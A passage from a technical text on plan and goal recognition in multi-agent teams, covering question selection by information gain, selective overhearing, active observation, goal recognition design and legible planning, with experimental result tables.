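| 7 | 11,759 | 14 | 18.3 | 18.9 | 27.8 |

Choosing questions by information gain reduced the number needed by up to half compared with choosing at random. Asking about the most probable plan did nearly as well, even though this rule can waste a question on a plan that almost every hypothesis contains.

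Even the best method needed about 18 questions after seven actions, which is too many to ask a student. An observer would have to stop early, and information gain had its clearest advantage over the first five questions. The students didn't answer the questions themselves. The answers came from records in which experts had marked the correct hypothesis, so they were always right and no student was interrupted. In a second, simulated test, about 30% of the hypotheses remained after every useful question had been asked, because the actions were inherently ambiguous.

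Asking questions would work better for the evacuation team in one respect, because the team's coherence would let an observer infer from one pilot's answer what the others are doing. But someone would have to modify the agents to answer questions, which Overseer's designers wanted to avoid.

### Choosing whom to overhear

Overseer could hear all of its team's messages, but an observer of a large organisation may have too few listeners to follow every conversation. Gutnik and Kaminka, in *Experiments in Selective Overhearing of Hierarchical Organizations*, simulated this problem with 50 agents in a pyramid of seven ranks. Each listener followed one agent at a time and heard all of that agent's conversations. The value of each conversation depended on its topic and the agent's role in it. The researchers compared the total value overheard with the maximum possible for the same number of listeners.

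An observer who could listen to only 30% of the agents at a time, and always followed the highest-ranking ones, collected at most about 70% of the possible value when there was no more than one conversation per agent. The highest-ranking agents have the most valuable conversations, but they are often idle. The observer did much better by switching to the highest-ranking agents who were talking at that moment.

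Another successful policy was to follow the agents with the most conversations, who usually had low ranks. When top-level conversations were worth three times as much as bottom-level ones, the better policy depended on how busy the organisation was. Following senior agents was better when there were few conversations. As activity increased, low-ranking agents took part in many conversations at once, and following them became the better policy. At very high activity, senior agents were busy too, and following them was better again. When top-level conversations were worth eight times as much, following senior agents was always better.

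The number of ranks made little difference, according to Gutnik and Kaminka's *An Empirical Study of Selective Overhearing in Hierarchical Organizations*. Both policies concentrate on the top and bottom of the hierarchy and mostly ignore the middle.

An observer can also combine the policies by having some listeners follow senior agents and others follow busy ones. In *From Centralized to Distributed Selective Overhearing*, Gutnik and Kaminka report that this worked better than either policy alone. They then removed the central controller and let the listeners choose for themselves. Performance fell most when listeners no longer knew where conversations were happening. Sharing a memory of past conversations hardly helped. Two listeners sometimes chose the same agent, but preventing only some of these collisions was often enough.

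These results measure the value of what the listeners heard, not how accurately they could infer a plan from it. A senior agent's conversation might be important but contain nothing new to the observer. An observer of the evacuation could instead follow the agent whose next message had the highest expected information gain. If announcements go to a whole subteam, the observer could hear them all by following one member of each subteam.

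Selective listening also makes silence weaker evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to a change that the agents always announce, but has a 50% chance of following the conversation in which they would announce it. Silence then lowers the probability to 1/3, rather than to 0 as it would if the observer followed every conversation.

### Moving to get a better view

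An observer that watches agents instead of listening to them can choose where to look. In an example from *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, the observer can place one monitor on a map to find out which of two destinations an agent is heading for. A square on the best route to both is a poor choice, because the agent will probably cross it either way. A square on the way to only one destination is much better, because the observer gets evidence whether or not the agent crosses it.

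In the paper's grid experiments, the observer can also move. One version always heads for the agent's most likely position. Another uses tree search, simulating possible moves and what it might see after each. It scores each resulting belief state mainly by summing the squares of the goals' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.82, so the search favours moves that are likely to make one goal clearly the most probable.

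The table shows how often the observer assigned the true goal, one of three candidates, a final probability above 0.5. The agent started three squares away in the small grid and ten squares away in the large one.

| How the observer moves | Evidence it uses | Small grid, near | Large grid, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Sightings only | 24% | 12% |
| Searches for the agent, then follows it | Sightings only | 66% | 16% |
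| Towards the agent's most likely position | Sightings and failures to see it | 82% | 60% |
| By tree search | Sightings and failures to see it | 82% | 30% |

Better movement alone accounts for the rise from 24% to 66% in the small grid, since the first two observers draw conclusions the same way. It made little difference in the large grid, where the agent was hard to find. Tree search did badly there because it looked only about four steps ahead on average, often too few to reach the agent. The simpler rule works well on a grid but requires the observer to know that getting closer helps. The experiments assume the agent does not react to being followed.

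### Redesigning the setting

Goal recognition design makes changes before the agents start, so that their goals will show sooner. Designers can add sensors or remove some of the agents' options. To compare designs, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, use worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd. This is the largest number of steps an agent can take while its observed actions still fit more than one goal:

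wcd = max |path|,

where the maximum is over all such paths and |path| is the number of steps, including unseen ones. A lower value is better for the observer.

In their example, a truck starts at location 1 with objects A and B, while object C is at location 2. The truck has one of two goals. The first is to take A to location 2 and both B and C to location 3. The second is to take A to location 3 and C to location 1. The truck always follows a shortest plan.

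| What the observer sees | Longest path that keeps the goal hidden | wcd |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Load A | 1 |
| Driving only | The whole plan for the first goal | 8 |
| Driving and the loading of B | Load A | 1 |

Both goals require A, so loading it does not show which goal the truck has. The truck then either loads B, which only the first goal requires, or drives away. If a roof covers the loading area, the observer sees the truck drive from location 1 to 2 and then to 3 under either goal. The truck can therefore finish all eight steps of the first goal without the observer being able to identify the goal. A single reliable sensor on B solves the problem, because if the truck leaves and the sensor has not reported any loading, the observer can rule out the first goal.

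Keren and colleagues find the longest hidden path with an ordinary planner. They give it two imaginary agents with different goals and count each of one agent's steps as slightly less than a full step until the agents' observable actions differ. The joint plan with the lowest total then keeps that agent's goal hidden for as long as possible. Only hidden actions on the longest path are worth exposing, because a sensor anywhere else would leave that path hidden.

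The next table gives the average wcd in the tests. In the first three rows, the observer could not see 20% of the possible actions, chosen at random. In the last row, it could not see loading or unloading. The designer could make up to four changes, none of which could make a goal more costly to reach.

| Problem | Everything visible | Some actions hidden | Sensors added | Actions removed | Either kind of change |
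|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10.36 | 11.10 | 10.91 | 11.10 | 10.91 |
| Grid with keys | 3.45 | 3.84 | 3.35 | 2.92 | 2.60 |
| Blocks | 2.06 | 2.82 | 2.67 | 2.45 | 2.15 |
| Deliveries, loading hidden | 3.77 | 4.87 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.34 |

Combining sensors with removing actions usually worked best, but most improvements were about one step. The figures are not fully comparable across columns. Sensors cannot reduce wcd below its value when everything is visible, yet in the second row it falls from 3.45 to 3.35. Some calculations ran out of time, so the averages probably cover different sets of problems.

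Overseer's operator already knows the team's goal, so a low wcd would not help. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes a stricter measure, worst-case plan distinctiveness, which counts the initial steps that two different plans share. A designer could use it to find where two evacuation routes stay indistinguishable for longest.

Real actions do not always have the intended result, so *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace, Keren and colleagues) replaces the fixed number of steps with an expected number. The observer in this paper sees only changes of position, not actions, and cannot tell some positions apart.

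In a small example, an agent's first move takes it to one of two middle positions that look the same to the observer. One time in five, it lands in the wrong position and needs an extra move to correct this. The observer cannot see the correction, so the agent takes an average of 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2 steps to reveal its goal. If a better sensor lets the observer tell the two positions apart, the correction itself reveals the goal, and the average falls to 2.

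Wayllace and colleagues tested 40 problems, including simulated network attacks. A single change to the design reduced expected wcd in 83.3% of them. The largest reductions were from 79 to 38 with better sensors and from 79 to 48 with removed actions. Better sensors helped more often than removing actions, probably because so much was hidden in these problems to begin with. When the program could make three changes, it finished only 64% of the problems within two days.

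These calculations assume that agents follow optimal plans, although Keren and colleagues' method can allow for limited waste. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the approach to other kinds of behaviour and lets the designer open blocked squares as well as close open ones.

### Agents that make their plans clear

An agent that wants an observer to understand it can choose actions that reveal its goal, even if they are less efficient. Researchers call such behaviour legible. In the earlier grid example, an agent heading for L could turn left at once instead of first going up towards M.

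In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) have a planner generate up to 200 plans for the agent's goal. For each plan, their program estimates what an observer would believe after each step, averages how close these beliefs come to the truth, and subtracts a penalty for length. The table compares the chosen plan with the shortest one when the observer sees every action. A legibility of 1.43 means the chosen plan scores 43% higher than the shortest.

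| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Deliveries | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |

Without a penalty, agents in the last two problems repeated actions just to make their goal more obvious. A small penalty kept much of the benefit at a reasonable cost for deliveries, but not for blocks. The benefit can also shrink when the observer misses part of the plan. For deliveries without a penalty, the legibility figure fell from 3.08 to 1.70 when the observer missed 20% of the plan, and to 1.15 when it missed 80%. Persiani and Hellström have not yet tested whether people find these plans clearer.

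A leader that moves legibly, choosing a route that makes its goal clear to an observer, can save its team time even if the route is longer. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) simulated a leader and a follower who had to collect six items together in an order only the leader knew. On grids of 10 × 10 squares and larger, the follower identified each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner when the leader moved legibly. The team finished significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes because the follower spent less time heading for the wrong item.

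The benefit was less consistent when the pair had to catch seven fleeing opponents. A legible leader reduced the average time from about 113 steps to 90 on the smallest grid, but made no clear difference on the two larger grids. Faria and colleagues suggest that the more direct leaders gave the opponents less time to group together.

A more informative message helps an eavesdropper in the same way that a legible route helps someone watching. Announcing every start and end would have multiplied the evacuation team's messages by about 20, but much smaller changes could remove a lot of uncertainty. The table shows the entropy measure applied to three possible changes.

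| Change | Extra messages | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Add "pick-up" or "set-down" to a land-troops message that the observer considers 86% likely to mean the pick-up | 0 | 0.59 bits |
| Report whether an unannounced 60-second step has ended, after 60 seconds of silence | 1 | 0.95 bits |
| Confirm a step that the observer already considers 98% likely | 1 | 0.14 bits |

Adding the extra word is the most efficient option because it takes almost no effort. The extra message sent during the silence removes nearly seven times as much uncertainty as the extra routine confirmation.

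STEAM's rule for sending messages is based only on whether teammates need the information. A designer could also count the expected benefit to the observer, measured in the same units as the drawbacks of sending a message. Each proxy could estimate this benefit by running its own copy of Overseer on the messages it hears, and send a short report whenever the copy's estimate became too uncertain or favoured the wrong step. This would again require modifying the agents, and clearer messages would also help any hostile eavesdropper.
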